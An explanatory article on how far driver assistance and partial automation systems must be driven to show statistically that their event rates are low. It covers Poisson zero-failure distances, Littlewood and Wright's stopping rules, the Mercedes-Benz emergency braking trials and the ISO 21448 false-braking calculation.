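# Test distance as evidence of safety for driver assistance and partial automation

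## Driver assistance, partial automation and the arithmetic of test distance

Driver assistance systems warn, brake, steer or hold a car's speed while a person drives. In partial automation, the most capable kind, the car steers and controls its speed together, and the driver has to supervise it at all times. Carmakers, regulators and researchers often cite distance driven as evidence that these systems are safe. Before a car goes on sale, the maker may report how many test kilometres its fleet covered without a car braking for no reason. Afterwards, it may publish how many kilometres its customers drove per crash. How strong this evidence is depends on three things that can be combined in one short calculation: which events were counted, how rare they have to be, and how far below the allowed rate the system's actual rate is.

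### Who is driving

The common vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. In it, the engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public education campaign PAVE, gives everyday examples. At level 0 it lists automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when a collision is close. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, as when adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the car ahead. At level 2 the car does both at once, centring itself in its lane while it controls its speed. At all three levels the person behind the wheel is driving, even with their feet off the pedals.

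Below level 3, the driver is the fallback at every moment. At level 3, while a feature such as a traffic jam chauffeur is active, the person in the driver's seat is not driving and has to take over only when the feature requests it.

SAE International excludes emergency braking from J3016 because the levels describe systems that drive on a sustained basis, and emergency braking intervenes only momentarily. The driver's role is the same either way, but a level 2 system works through every kilometre that its maker credits to it, while emergency braking is inactive for almost every kilometre. A long test drive therefore mostly shows that emergency braking stays inactive when it should. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between J3016 and what car users, makers and policymakers understand and need, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to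 devise.

Level 2 also has a legal meaning. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approval rules for such systems, the driver remains responsible for the car throughout. The crash rate of these cars therefore measures the driver and the system together. If the car drifts towards the verge and the driver pulls it back, no crash is recorded and the distance still counts towards the total. UNECE also warns that the better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will watch it over time. A crash rate alone cannot distinguish a good system with an inattentive driver from a mediocre system with an alert one.

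### What to count

An event here is anything counted per kilometre. For emergency braking, the two obvious events to count are false activations, where the system brakes when there is no danger, and missed detections, where it fails to brake when there is. Betschinske and Peters (2025) point out in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* that both definitions depend on when braking is "required", and that engineers use the word in three ways. Braking may be required because the driver would expect it, because the situation exceeds a threshold on some measure of criticality, or because a collision would otherwise happen.

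When the car ahead slows to turn off the road, the emergency brake may activate even though the driver behind can see that the gap will open in time. This braking is false judged by the driver's expectation and the outcome, but it may well be correct judged by time to collision. Test engineers often settle such cases by having people label the recordings, but two labellers can disagree about the same scene. A labeller may even credit the system with correct braking when it reacted to an object that did not exist (a "ghost object"), if the scene happened to look dangerous for another reason.

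Missed detections are even harder to count on the road. The system's braking leaves a record, but when it fails to brake, the only trace is the driver's own reaction, which looks like ordinary driving. The number of missed detections per kilometre also depends as much on how often dangers arise as on the system, because the system can miss only dangers that occur.

Some makers publish a ratio instead. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency brake with a learned trigger that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto put into hundreds of thousands of cars. Over a billion kilometres, it made more than 100 correct activations for each false one. That is a strong result for the quality of its decisions, but the ratio does not give the number of false activations per kilometre. A ratio of 100 to one is consistent with one false braking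 per 100,000 km or one per ten million, depending on how often the brake acts.

Crashes, injuries and deaths measure harm directly, but injuries are rarer than crashes, and deaths are rarer still. They also need definitions. UNECE counts a "safety-critical occurrence" when the system is on during a collision in which somebody needs medical assistance, or in which airbags or similar restraints deploy, so a collision that only dents a bumper doesn't count. A maker that counts only airbag crashes will publish a lower rate than one that counts every contact, even if the cars and roads are the same.

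### From a rate to a distance

Suppose that events happen at random at an average rate of r per kilometre. Cut a distance d into n short stretches, so short that two events in one stretch are practically impossible. Each stretch then has a chance r·d/n of containing an event, and the chance that all n stretches are free of events is

(1 − r·d/n)^n.

As the stretches get shorter and n grows, this expression approaches the exponential function exp(−r·d). A process of this kind is called a Poisson process. The expected number of events over the distance is r·d, so when one event is expected, the chance of seeing none is exp(−1), or 37%.

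This is why a clean record can mean so little. Let the limit be one event per million kilometres. A system that sits exactly at that limit will complete a million kilometres without an event more than a third of the time. To rule out luck of that size the test has to be longer, and the tester has to decide how much luck to tolerate. The confidence level expresses that decision: it is one minus the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes the test by luck. At 95% confidence that chance may be no more than 5%, so

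exp(−r·d) = 0.05, and therefore d = −ln(0.05)/r = 3.00/r.

The zero-failure distance is how far a car must drive without a single event to show, at a given confidence, that its event rate is below a limit r. It equals −ln(1 − confidence)/r. For a limit of one event per million kilometres, it is 3 million km at 95% confidence and 4.6 million km at 99%. Ten test cars that each cover 500 km a day need 600 days to drive 3 million km. With the American road death rate as the limit, the formula gives the often-quoted 275 million miles at 95% confidence.

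A test can also allow some events. The chance of exactly k events over the distance is exp(−m)·m^k/k!, where m is the expected number, r·d. If the test allows one event, the chances of zero and one event must add up to 5%, so exp(−m)·(1 + m) = 0.05 and m is 4.74. The value of m is 6.30 if the test allows two events and 7.75 if it allows three. With a limit of one event per million km, a tester who allows one event must plan 4.74 million km instead of 3 million.

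A test with 95% confidence will pass a system at the limit or worse at most one time in twenty. The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that the system is safe.

### Good systems that fail

The confidence level protects the public from a bad system that passes the test by luck, but a maker's good system can still fail by chance. The test's power is the probability that a system better than the limit passes.

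A system that is safer than the limit often has a poor chance of passing the zero-failure test. A system twice as good as the limit, with one event per two million kilometres, will produce 1.5 events on average over the 3 million km of the test. Its chance of producing none, and so passing, is exp(−1.5), or about 22%. A system ten times better than the limit passes 74% of the time, and a maker who wants an 80% chance of passing needs a system about 13 times better than the limit.

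Allowing events helps, at a price in distance. For a limit of one event per million kilometres:

| Events allowed | Distance at 95% confidence | Distance at 99% confidence | Chance that a system twice as good as the limit passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million km | 4.61 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 million km | 6.64 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 million km | 8.41 million km | 39% |
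| 3 | 7.75 million km | 10.05 million km | 46% |

To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the tester would have to allow twelve events and drive 19.4 million km, more than six times the zero-failure distance. The tester therefore cannot set the length of the test without an estimate of how good the system is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems, derives the number of test cases from both error rates. The zero-failure distance is the shortest test that can give the chosen confidence, but a sensible maker would seldom want to rely on a test that short. A single event during it is weak evidence that the system is bad.

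### Five assumptions

The calculation holds only under these conditions:

- The rate is constant, so that events are as likely on the last kilometre as on the first.
- Events are independent, so that one makes the next neither more nor less likely.
- The driving is representative, with the mix of roads, weather, traffic and drivers that customers will meet.
- The system stays unchanged, so that the software and sensors on sale are the ones that covered the distance.
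- The test team notices every event and classifies it correctly.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, reviewed the statistical models researchers use for self-driving cars and found the same weak points. They think the model can still be a useful approximation, although software updates and changing surroundings can break its assumptions of a constant rate and independence. They also describe distance testing as random sampling, in which each test kilometre is a draw from the situations of real driving. The result applies only to the mix of situations from which the kilometres came.

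An experiment by Betschinske and Peters shows how misleading test distance can be when the type of road is ignored. They wrote a simple emergency braking function and simulated it on traffic filmed by drones. It never braked in 35,961 km of motorway driving, but in 602 km at intersections it produced 169 interventions that they could evaluate, about one every 3.6 km. These included both justified and false braking. By the zero-failure formula, the motorway distance alone would show with 95% confidence that the function intervenes less than once in 12,000 km. The calculation is correct, but the result applies only to motorways, where steady traffic seldom brings two cars close enough to a collision to trigger the brake.

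The zero-failure test assumes that the team notices every event, and this assumption gets too little attention. If the team catches only half of the events, a system exactly at the limit will pass 22% of the time instead of 5%. Events are hard to identify for braking systems. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) observe that a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that the braking was necessary. Somebody has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also examined logs that record only that the software failed, and not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They studied self-driving software, but a driver assistance log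 with a single column for "failure" has the same defect.

### Littlewood and Wright's stopping rule

The zero-failure formula reached the car industry from nuclear engineering. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the version in ISO 21448, a car safety standard, to *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997). The 1997 paper deals with a problem that came from software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had offered to show that this software would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand by running 5,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, 4,603 failure-free demands are enough.

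What should happen if one demand did fail? Nobody would license reactor software with a known fault, so the fault had to go. The proposal was then to treat the repaired software as completely new and set it the same test again, with no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure. This looked strict. Littlewood and Wright showed that it could be too lenient, since it also throws away the bad news. A failure early in the test suggests that the software is poor, perhaps because the team was careless or the task too complex. And if the tester repeats the same test often enough, any software will pass in the end. (For a system exactly at the limit and a test at 95% confidence, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one pass.)

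Their alternative counts the distance and failures from all attempts together. For continuously running systems they assumed a Poisson process and arrived at the formula above, −ln(1 − confidence) divided by the limit. They then calculated how long the total test must be once one, two or more failures have occurred. The table gives these totals for 99% confidence. If a car has to show fewer than one event per million kilometres and has its first event after 1 million km, it must drive another 5.64 million km without one, compared with 4.61 million at the start. If the first event comes after 4 million km, it must drive another 2.64 million.

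The repair itself does not count in the software's favour in this scheme. Littlewood and Wright justify this by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The limited evidence suggests that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude, and that many are very small. They concede that a bad repair can introduce a new fault that makes the software much worse, and that their model does not account for this. The same problem arises with every software update during a car's test, because the kilometres before the update were driven with a slightly different system.

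There is also disagreement about what a test proves if it continues after an event. Littlewood and Wright took a Bayesian approach, starting from the belief that all rates are equally likely and revising it with the test results. On that view only the total distance and the number of events matter, so a tester may carry on after a failure. On the classical view, the 5% is the maximum chance that the whole procedure passes a system exactly at the limit, and Betschinske and colleagues insist that a tester who planned for zero events may not extend the test when one occurs. Both approaches give the same distances, but if the tester plans 3 million km and extends the test to 4.74 million after a first event, a system exactly at the limit gets a second chance and passes about 7.6% of the time. On the classical view, the tester therefore has to fix the number of allowed events before the test starts.

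Littlewood and Wright themselves did not much like the formula that the car standard took over. They argued that a regulator wants to know how the system will behave from now on, that confidence that a rate lies below a limit does not answer this, and that it would be "very rash" to act as if the rate really were at the limit. They preferred to set the requirement as a probability of no failure over a stated future period. Under the same starting belief, a system that has covered a distance t without an event will cover a further distance s without one with probability t/(t + s). After 3 million clean test kilometres, the chance of another 3 million clean ones is one half. The chance that a fleet of customers will drive 300 million km without an event is 1%. The predictive rule also requires more extra testing after a failure. At 99% confidence, one event raises the total from 4.61 to 6.64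 million km under the ordinary rule, and to 9.23 million under a matching predictive requirement. Under the predictive rule, every failure, however late, makes the next test longer than the one before.

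## Road endurance testing of emergency braking at Mercedes-Benz

Carmakers sold cars with automatic braking systems years before any car standard required a calculation like Littlewood and Wright's. They prepared these systems for release much as they did new engines, by building prototypes, driving them long distances and fixing the faults that appeared. The figures Mercedes-Benz published from its road trials around 2010 show what this practice could prove about its emergency braking system.

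### 36 million kilometres for a whole car

When Mercedes-Benz presented a new E-Class in Geneva in March 2009, Thomas Weber, the board member for car development, said it had undergone 36 million km of test driving, along with virtual tests of digital prototypes. According to BenzInsider's *Geneva 2009* (2009), he called it the most comprehensive test programme of any Mercedes to that date. He was talking about quality, and the distance covers testing of the whole car, from the engines to the seats. A Mercedes manager told the trade publication Just Auto that engineers also used the drives to check the navigation system's maps. The car had automatic emergency braking, but the total does not show how far the prototypes drove with the final version of that system or how often it activated.

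The next E-Class covered far less. *W213 Mercedes-Benz E-Class in development* (2015) reports that 1,200 prototypes drove over 12 million km in four years, or about 10,000 km per car. If the earlier 36 million km had been based on a required event rate, the next E-Class would have needed a similar distance.

### A trial with a thousand ordinary drivers

Researchers often quote another Mercedes figure, that validating a single driver assistance system takes up to 2 million test kilometres. It comes from a 2010 conference paper by Markus Fach and colleagues at the company. Their 2011 chapter in Bruder and Winner's *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung*, the proceedings of a conference in Darmstadt, describes the 2 million km as one trial shared by six systems.

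Mercedes ran the trial itself, when the systems were close to production and the company had cleared them for public roads. More than 1,000 ordinary drivers took part, and about a fifth of the distance was in the United States. The cars stored about 300,000 recordings of measurements and video, or roughly one every 6 km. Engineers later reviewed the activations and sometimes also had the driver rate them. The chapter gives interim results. The last column below multiplies the published rates by 2 million km, assuming every system was active throughout.

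| System | Distance per activation | Activations in 2 million km |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping assist (warns) | 12–20 km | 100,000–160,000 |
| Active lane keeping assist (brakes the wheels on one side) | 125–150 km | 14,000–16,000 |
| Distance warning | 170–250 km | 8,000–12,000 |
| Brake assist (strengthens the driver's braking) | 10,000–20,000 km | 100–200 |
| Active blind spot assist | 15,000–25,000 km | 80–140 |
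| Emergency brake, first stage | 50,000–100,000 km | 20–40 |
| Emergency brake, second stage | no activation | 0 |

The emergency brake, which Mercedes sold as PRE-SAFE Brake, first brakes with part of its force and then, if a collision is almost certain, with full force. The trial produced a large sample of lane system activations, but only a few dozen partial brakings and no full brakings. The table also doesn't separate justified activations from false ones, so the 50,000 to 100,000 km between partial brakings is not a false activation rate.

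### Two million kilometres without a full braking

The last row lists no full brakings in 2 million km, so by the zero-failure formula their rate is below one per 670,000 km at 95% confidence. Fach and colleagues do not make this calculation or state a maximum allowed rate.

The limit is loose for a car that will sell in large numbers. If 100,000 customers each drive 15,000 km a year, a rate of one false full braking per 670,000 km would mean about 2,250 false full brakings a year.

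The trial gave no evidence about whether the brake could stop the car in an emergency. Hermann Winner and Alexander Weitzel of the Technical University of Darmstadt, in another chapter of the proceedings, estimate that a driver really needs such a brake roughly once in a million kilometres. At that rate, the whole trial would typically include two emergencies, and the chance of it including none is about 14%. A car with its second stage disconnected would have produced the same record. To find out whether the brake works, engineers have to stage emergencies on a test track or in simulation.

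### The driver as safety net

Mercedes based the release on controllability, the likelihood that the driver or others can prevent harm when a system behaves incorrectly, and not on the test distance. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires drivers to be able to control their vehicle, and the industry's *Code of Practice* for driver assistance, produced by the European research project RESPONSE in 2006, applied the same idea to the new systems. The driver had to be able to override the system at any time, for example by steering or accelerating.

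Engineers assumed that if test drivers could handle a set of example situations, anyone with a driving licence could handle those and the untested ones too. This assumption made testing affordable. It rested partly on the licence requirements, since holders had to be old enough and fit to drive, and had to have passed an examination.

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, also takes controllability into account. It was still a draft when the Mercedes chapter appeared, and the chapter presents the draft's risk table with numerical factors. One factor, between 0.001 and 1, represents how often the dangerous situation arises. The controllability factor is 0.01 if drivers can easily cope, 0.1 if they usually can, and 1 if they can hardly cope or not at all. Their product, together with the severity of the possible injuries, determines how strictly engineers must guard against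 the fault. A fault that can kill in an everyday situation is in the strictest class, D, if drivers can hardly control it, and two classes lower, in B, if they can control it easily.

When emergency braking triggers falsely, the driver behind has to avoid a collision. To test how well drivers could do this, Mercedes had ordinary drivers follow another car in its Berlin simulator, with coloured bars on the screen to help them keep a suitable and repeatable distance. The car ahead then braked with full force for no reason. The engineers recorded whether the following driver hit it and used the result to set the controllability factor. Fach and colleagues do not report how many drivers crashed.

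Such experiments have the same statistical limits as test distance. If the factors are read as the share of drivers who fail, it takes 29 participants with no failures to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 10% fail, and 299 to show that fewer than 1% do. The Mercedes engineers concede that tests with participants can prove the best class only in theory. To distinguish it from the middle one, they used experts, who had to judge from an ordinary driver's point of view. One study of how cars twist when the brakes act on only one side used six experts.

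### The untested driver

This evidence shows that drivers can correct the system, but it gives much less information about how often they will. The driver's reliability was an assumption in the safety case. Winner and Weitzel similarly argue that because assistance systems leave the decision to the driver, their makers never had to discuss whether the system drives better than a person. Engineers assumed that a driver who could always override the system would drive no worse with it, and probably better.

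There were already reasons for doubt. At the same conference, Mark Vollrath presented studies of how drivers become less able to intervene by hand as automation increases. Doubts about level 2 have since grown. Wiggerich notes in *Bewertung der Sicherheit der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion von Level 2 Systemen* that experiments and crash analyses have found problems in how drivers and these systems interact. How often drivers have to step in also differs between manufacturers.

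Mercedes engineers checked whether each activation of the active lane keeping assist was justified, and whether the driver's reaction to it made the situation more critical. But more than 1,000 people drove a total of 2 million km, an average of less than 2,000 km each. That is perhaps a month or two of ordinary driving, too short to show how closely drivers will watch the system after a year, when they have come to trust it.

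The makers' case is strongest for the emergency brake, which acts only in the last moments before a crash, when the driver has not reacted properly. Winner and Weitzel consider this phase extremely easy to recognise compared with the rest of driving, because only what could lead to a collision within about a second matters. They add that this is the one case in which the driver is no longer available as a safety net, so it matters much more that the brake is right. Road drives were useful here because they brought up situations that nobody had thought to specify. Makers could also point out that traffic had grown over the decades while the number of accidents stayed level and deaths fell. That is weak evidence for any single test method, because seat belts, airbags and better roads contributed too.

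There was also no agreed figure for the makers to meet. Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014), in *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, a study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, observe that society may never have explicitly defined the risk it accepts on the road. The accepted risk follows implicitly from the safety technology ready for production and from what drivers can do. They also found that existing methods could not show objectively that a test covers every possible situation. An emergency braking system can therefore meet its specification and still respond wrongly in a situation the specification left out.

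The case is much weaker for a level 2 system, because the driver has to be reliable for the whole distance, and a short trial with new users is the weakest test of that reliability.

### False and missed activations

Mercedes's long distance without a full braking partly reflects where its engineers set the system's braking threshold. An emergency braking system estimates the likelihood of a collision from sensor data and brakes when the estimate crosses that threshold. A higher threshold reduces false activations, such as braking for a harmless shadow or a parked car on a bend, but causes the system to miss more real emergencies. The receiver operating characteristic curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of real dangers the system detects against the share of harmless situations it mistakes for danger. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so reducing both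 kinds of error requires better sensors or better software.

In the trial, the distance warning came on every 170 to 250 km, or 4,000 to 6,000 times per million kilometres. A driver needs emergency braking about once in that distance. If the system mistook one in a thousand of these warning situations for an emergency, it would brake falsely four to six times for every real emergency.

Makers set the threshold for automatic braking high because a false activation creates a new danger, and the driver behind cannot override it. A missed activation leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the system, as long as they have not come to rely on it. But a high threshold also keeps the brake inactive in some crashes that it could have softened or prevented. Endurance driving measures only false activations, so a maker who judges a brake by the kilometres driven without a false activation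 can improve the result simply by raising the threshold.

### Many variants, one distance

The distance is also evidence only for the version of the car that was tested. Winner and Weitzel estimated that 100 million test kilometres for a self-driving car on motorways would cost several hundred million euros, or several euros per kilometre. At that price a 2 million km trial costs several million euros, which a large carmaker can afford once. But they point out that the test would have to start again after every change to the system, and a carmaker sells many versions at the same time. In a 2010 dissertation, Burgdorf calculated that the BMW 318i alone had 160 × 2^70 possible variants, counting every combination of body, engine, gearbox and equipment. Most of these differences don't affect the emergency brake, but a different body or brake system may, so someone has to decide which ones do.

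In practice, carmakers drive a few versions and argue that the others behave alike. United Nations rules on car brakes already accept this approach for electronic stability control, where a maker can test one version physically and show by simulation that others comply. Mercedes could also run improved software on situations it had recorded in the trial. For self-driving cars, which no driver supervises, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017) concluded that proving safety by road driving is not economically feasible before mass use. The Darmstadt group put the distance needed for motorways at 6.6 billion km.

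Mercedes-Benz has since moved some of its test driving off public roads. The company says numerous test drives can now take place at its proving ground in Immendingen, which has 68 km of tracks. Proving-ground tests are useful for repeating a difficult traffic situation, but they cannot measure how often customers encounter it.

The public figure for Mercedes-Benz's current level 2 systems is the distance driven in use. Gizmodo (2026) reported in January 2026 that drivers had covered roughly 15 million miles (24 million km) with MB.Drive Assist, which was already available in several models. Without a count of false full braking events, this distance sets no limit on their rate. If there had been none, the limit would be one per 8 million km, twelve times tighter than the one from the trial.

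Test distances for the newer MB.Drive Assist Pro, which also drives on city streets under the driver's supervision, are hard to attribute to one system because Mercedes-Benz develops it with different partners. According to a company page updated in November 2026, the partner is Nvidia for Western markets and Momenta for China, and Mercedes-Benz has added the British company Wayve for a further model. After starting in China and North America, the company planned to offer the system in Germany from the end of 2026, first in Stuttgart and Munich, as La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (2026). A kilometre driven in China with Momenta's software is weak evidence about the Nvidia version in Stuttgart, even though both have the same name.

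## The ISO 21448 calculation for false emergency braking

Mercedes-Benz finished its trial with 2 million km and no full braking, but there was no agreed limit for judging that result. Since 2022 carmakers have had a published method for deriving one. An annex to ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes a worked example for false activation of an emergency brake. The carmaker first works out the limit, which is the new part of the method, and then puts it into the zero-failure formula.

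### Misjudgement without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with harm from a system that works as designed but misjudges the scene. Engineers call this subject SOTIF. The standard applies, for example, when an emergency brake's radar works perfectly but the software mistakes a steel bridge for a stationary car. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as the radar losing power. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, describes the aim of SOTIF as making dangerous behaviour less likely in both known and unknown scenarios.

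The standard covers emergency systems and automation levels 1 to 5, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. It leaves out established functions such as airbags and stability control. The standard is not a law, but assessors who approve level 3 lane keeping systems under UN Regulation No 157 must be competent in it. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer judges whether people can generally control each hazard and whether the hazard is harmless. If neither is true, the manufacturer must set an acceptance criterion, which is the highest rate of harm that counts as tolerable. The standard has no strictness classes like those that ISO 26262 derives from severity, exposure and controllability.

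Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, regard leaving exposure out at this stage as a step back from ISO 26262, and they found no explanation for it. They also point out that the binding part of ISO 21448 never requires a maker to express risk as a number. A maker may argue the whole case in words, so the calculation below is optional.

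### From hazard to validation target

Betschinske and colleagues reconstructed the example step by step. The hazardous behaviour is braking when there is no danger, which can cause the car behind to hit the braking car. This behaviour needs an acceptance criterion because the driver behind cannot always prevent the collision and it may injure somebody.

The next step is a benchmark. In the example, the brake may activate falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

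B = M/A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles in a country drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. To be careful, the maker should use the upper end of the estimate for M and the lower end for A, which makes B longer and the limit stricter.

Two factors adjust the result. The safety factor κ₁ is at least 1 and tightens the limit by whatever margin the maker chooses. The factor κ₂ is below 1 and allows for rear-end collisions that happened after a driver braked for a good reason. The natural way to apply it is to remove those collisions from the benchmark, since they are not the human equivalent of a false activation. The accepted rate of harm is then

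A_H = κ₂/(κ₁·B).

This acceptance criterion does not depend on any test method. To check it on the road, the maker needs a validation target, a test result that counts as meeting the criterion. The example assumes that false activations follow a Poisson process and allows none during the test, so the target is the zero-failure distance

τ = −ln(1 − confidence)/A_H.

The benchmark compares false brakings with collisions, which is strict because most false brakings end without a collision. It is also lenient because it includes all human rear-end collisions, and no emergency brake can prevent all of them. Betschinske and colleagues therefore suggest a further factor for the share of these collisions that the brake prevents.

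### The example with American figures

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, gives M as 3.294 trillion miles (5.30 trillion km) and estimates that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes of all types.

The number of rear-end collisions needs an assumption. Mobileye's *Which types of collisions are the most dangerous*, a page from a supplier of driver assistance cameras, quotes 3.89 million a year from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation. That is about 30% of the 13.1 million crashes which the National Safety Council estimates for 2024, a total that includes unreported ones. The two figures may refer to different years, but 30% is a reasonable working share. Applied to the police-reported total, it gives 1.85 million rear-end collisions, and therefore

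B = 5.30 trillion km / 1.85 million = 2.86 million km.

With both factors set to 1, the brake is allowed to activate falsely at most once per 2.86 million km. Test cars with no false activations have to drive 3.17 million km to show this at 67% confidence, 8.57 million km at 95% and 13.2 million km at 99%. Fifty cars that each cover 500 km a day would need almost a year to reach the 95% target. The 2 million km Mercedes-Benz trial would have shown compliance with only about 50% confidence.

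The factors change these distances considerably. If the safety factor is 2 and half of all rear-end collisions are attributed to justified braking (both values are invented), the limit becomes one per 11.4 million km and the 95% target grows to 34 million km.

By comparison, the difference between one year's statistics and the next hardly matters. Combining the higher mileage of 2024 with the lower crash count of 2023 lengthens B by less than 1%. The definition of a rear-end collision matters far more:

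| Rear-end collisions counted | Number a year | B (million km) | Target at 67% (million km) | Target at 95% (million km) | Target at 99% (million km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including unreported | 3.89 million | 1.36 | 1.51 | 4.08 | 6.28 |
| Police-reported | 1.85 million | 2.86 | 3.17 | 8.57 | 13.2 |
| Police-reported, with injury or death | 0.51 million | 10.3 | 11.4 | 30.9 | 47.5 |
| Fatal | 2,603 | 2,040 | 2,260 | 6,100 | 9,380 |

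The third row assumes that 28% of rear-end collisions injure someone, the same share as for police-reported crashes in general. The number of fatal collisions comes from *Ranking crash types*, a page on crashes in 2024 from the law firm Omega Law.

There is a good argument for the third row. ISO 21448 takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262, and Putze and colleagues note that this definition covers injury to people but not damage to property. Nearly three quarters of American police-reported crashes damage only property. A maker who includes these crashes in the benchmark shortens the test by a factor of more than three, but compares the brake with events that are not harm under the standard.

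### Choosing the confidence level

Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67% confidence, and that the standard sets a minimum safety factor of 1 but no minimum confidence level. At 67% confidence, a system whose false braking rate is exactly at the limit passes the test one time in three. A system with twice that rate still passes 11% of the time, compared with 0.01% at 99% confidence.

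Their paper also states that going from 67% to 99% confidence multiplies the test distance by 4.6, but the formula gives 4.15. The distance is proportional to −ln(1 − confidence), which is 1.109 at 67% and 4.605 at 99%. A factor of 4.6 would be right for a starting point of 63%, where −ln(1 − confidence) is almost exactly 1 and the test distance is about equal to the average distance between events at the limit. Either the 67% or the 4.6 is slightly off, but higher confidence requires much more test distance in both cases.

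A higher confidence level also requires a better braking system. For an 80% chance of passing with no events, the system's false braking rate must be about 5 times lower than the limit at 67% confidence and about 21 times lower at 99%. A maker under time pressure therefore has two reasons to prefer the lower confidence level.

Betschinske and colleagues found no published proposal to reduce test distance simply by lowering the confidence level, although that is the easiest way. They warn that others could interpret an unjustified reduction as negligence. They also review sequential, Bayesian and extreme-value methods, which are meant to provide more evidence per kilometre.

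### When a false braking does no harm

The example treats every false braking as if it were a collision. The annex also contains a way to correct this, which uses the same three ideas as ISO 26262. A false braking causes harm only if somebody is close enough behind to be in danger (exposure), if that driver cannot avoid the collision (uncontrollability), and if the collision is bad enough to count (severity). The accepted rate of false braking is therefore

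accepted rate of false braking = accepted rate of harm / (exposure × uncontrollability × severity).

Take some invented but plausible values:

- In 30% of false brakings, another vehicle is close behind.
- In 20% of those cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision.
- Half of these collisions are serious enough for the police to record them.

The product is 0.03, so 3 in 100 false brakings would lead to a police-reported collision. The accepted rate rises from one per 2.86 million km to one per 86,000 km, and the 95% target falls from 8.57 million to 257,000 km. The fifty test cars would cover that distance in less than two weeks. The 2 million km that Mercedes-Benz drove without a full braking is nearly eight times this target.

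The split also shows that the severity of the benchmark need not change the result. On the figures above, about 0.14% of police-reported rear-end collisions are fatal. A maker who starts from the rate of fatal collisions and divides it by 0.14% also gets one event per 2.86 million km. The choice of benchmark matters only if collisions after false braking are more or less severe than ordinary ones, which they may be because the car ahead brakes hard for no visible reason. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing such hazards, estimates the severity of a particular kind of collision from the change in speed on impact and crash statistics on injuries.

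The new limit shortens the test distance but allows more collisions in the fleet. If 100,000 customers each drive 15,000 km a year, a brake at that limit would activate falsely about 17,500 times a year and cause about 525 police-reported collisions. At the benchmark rate, the same drivers would themselves run into the car ahead about 525 times a year, so the brake would have to prevent all of those collisions just to compensate for the ones it caused.

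Before the split, the strict assumption that every false braking causes a collision hid this problem. Once the maker drops that assumption, the calculation needs the further factor that Betschinske and colleagues suggest. If the brake prevents 40% of rear-end collisions (also an invented figure), the limit tightens to one false braking per 214,000 km, and the 95% target is 642,000 km.

### Objections to the split

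Putze and colleagues criticise the formula because its probabilities depend on one another more than the notation allows. In the annex, severity depends only on the situation being uncontrollable, but it should also depend on the exposure and on the behaviour that caused the situation. Suppose a maker takes the 50% for severity from all near misses and collisions on the road, many of them in slow queues. If this brake activates falsely mostly on fast roads, where 80% of the resulting collisions are serious enough to record, the product is 0.048 instead of 0.03. The 95% target should then be 411,000 km, but the maker would stop at 257,000 km.

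Putze and colleagues also object that a single term for the hazardous behaviour assumes that only one behaviour leads to the harm. Automatic emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes fully or partly for no reason, or much harder than a real danger requires. Their example is a car behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls, and either way the ice may hit it and injure the people inside. They therefore propose adding up the probabilities over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and dangerous event, which gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. A maker who divides the accepted harm equally between two behaviours halves the accepted rate for each and doubles the test distance needed, although the same test drive can serve for both.

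The annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data, but the system itself can influence them. Putze and colleagues show with the truck example that a car meets trucks ahead more often if its system works only when it follows another vehicle. This objection is weaker for an emergency brake, since the driver chooses the route, the lane and the speed. It still applies if the brake tends to trigger falsely in particular conditions, such as dense city traffic, where another car is usually close behind. Field data from ordinary cars are a poor guide to these probabilities for a level 2 system, because it controls the gap to the car ahead and may change lanes.

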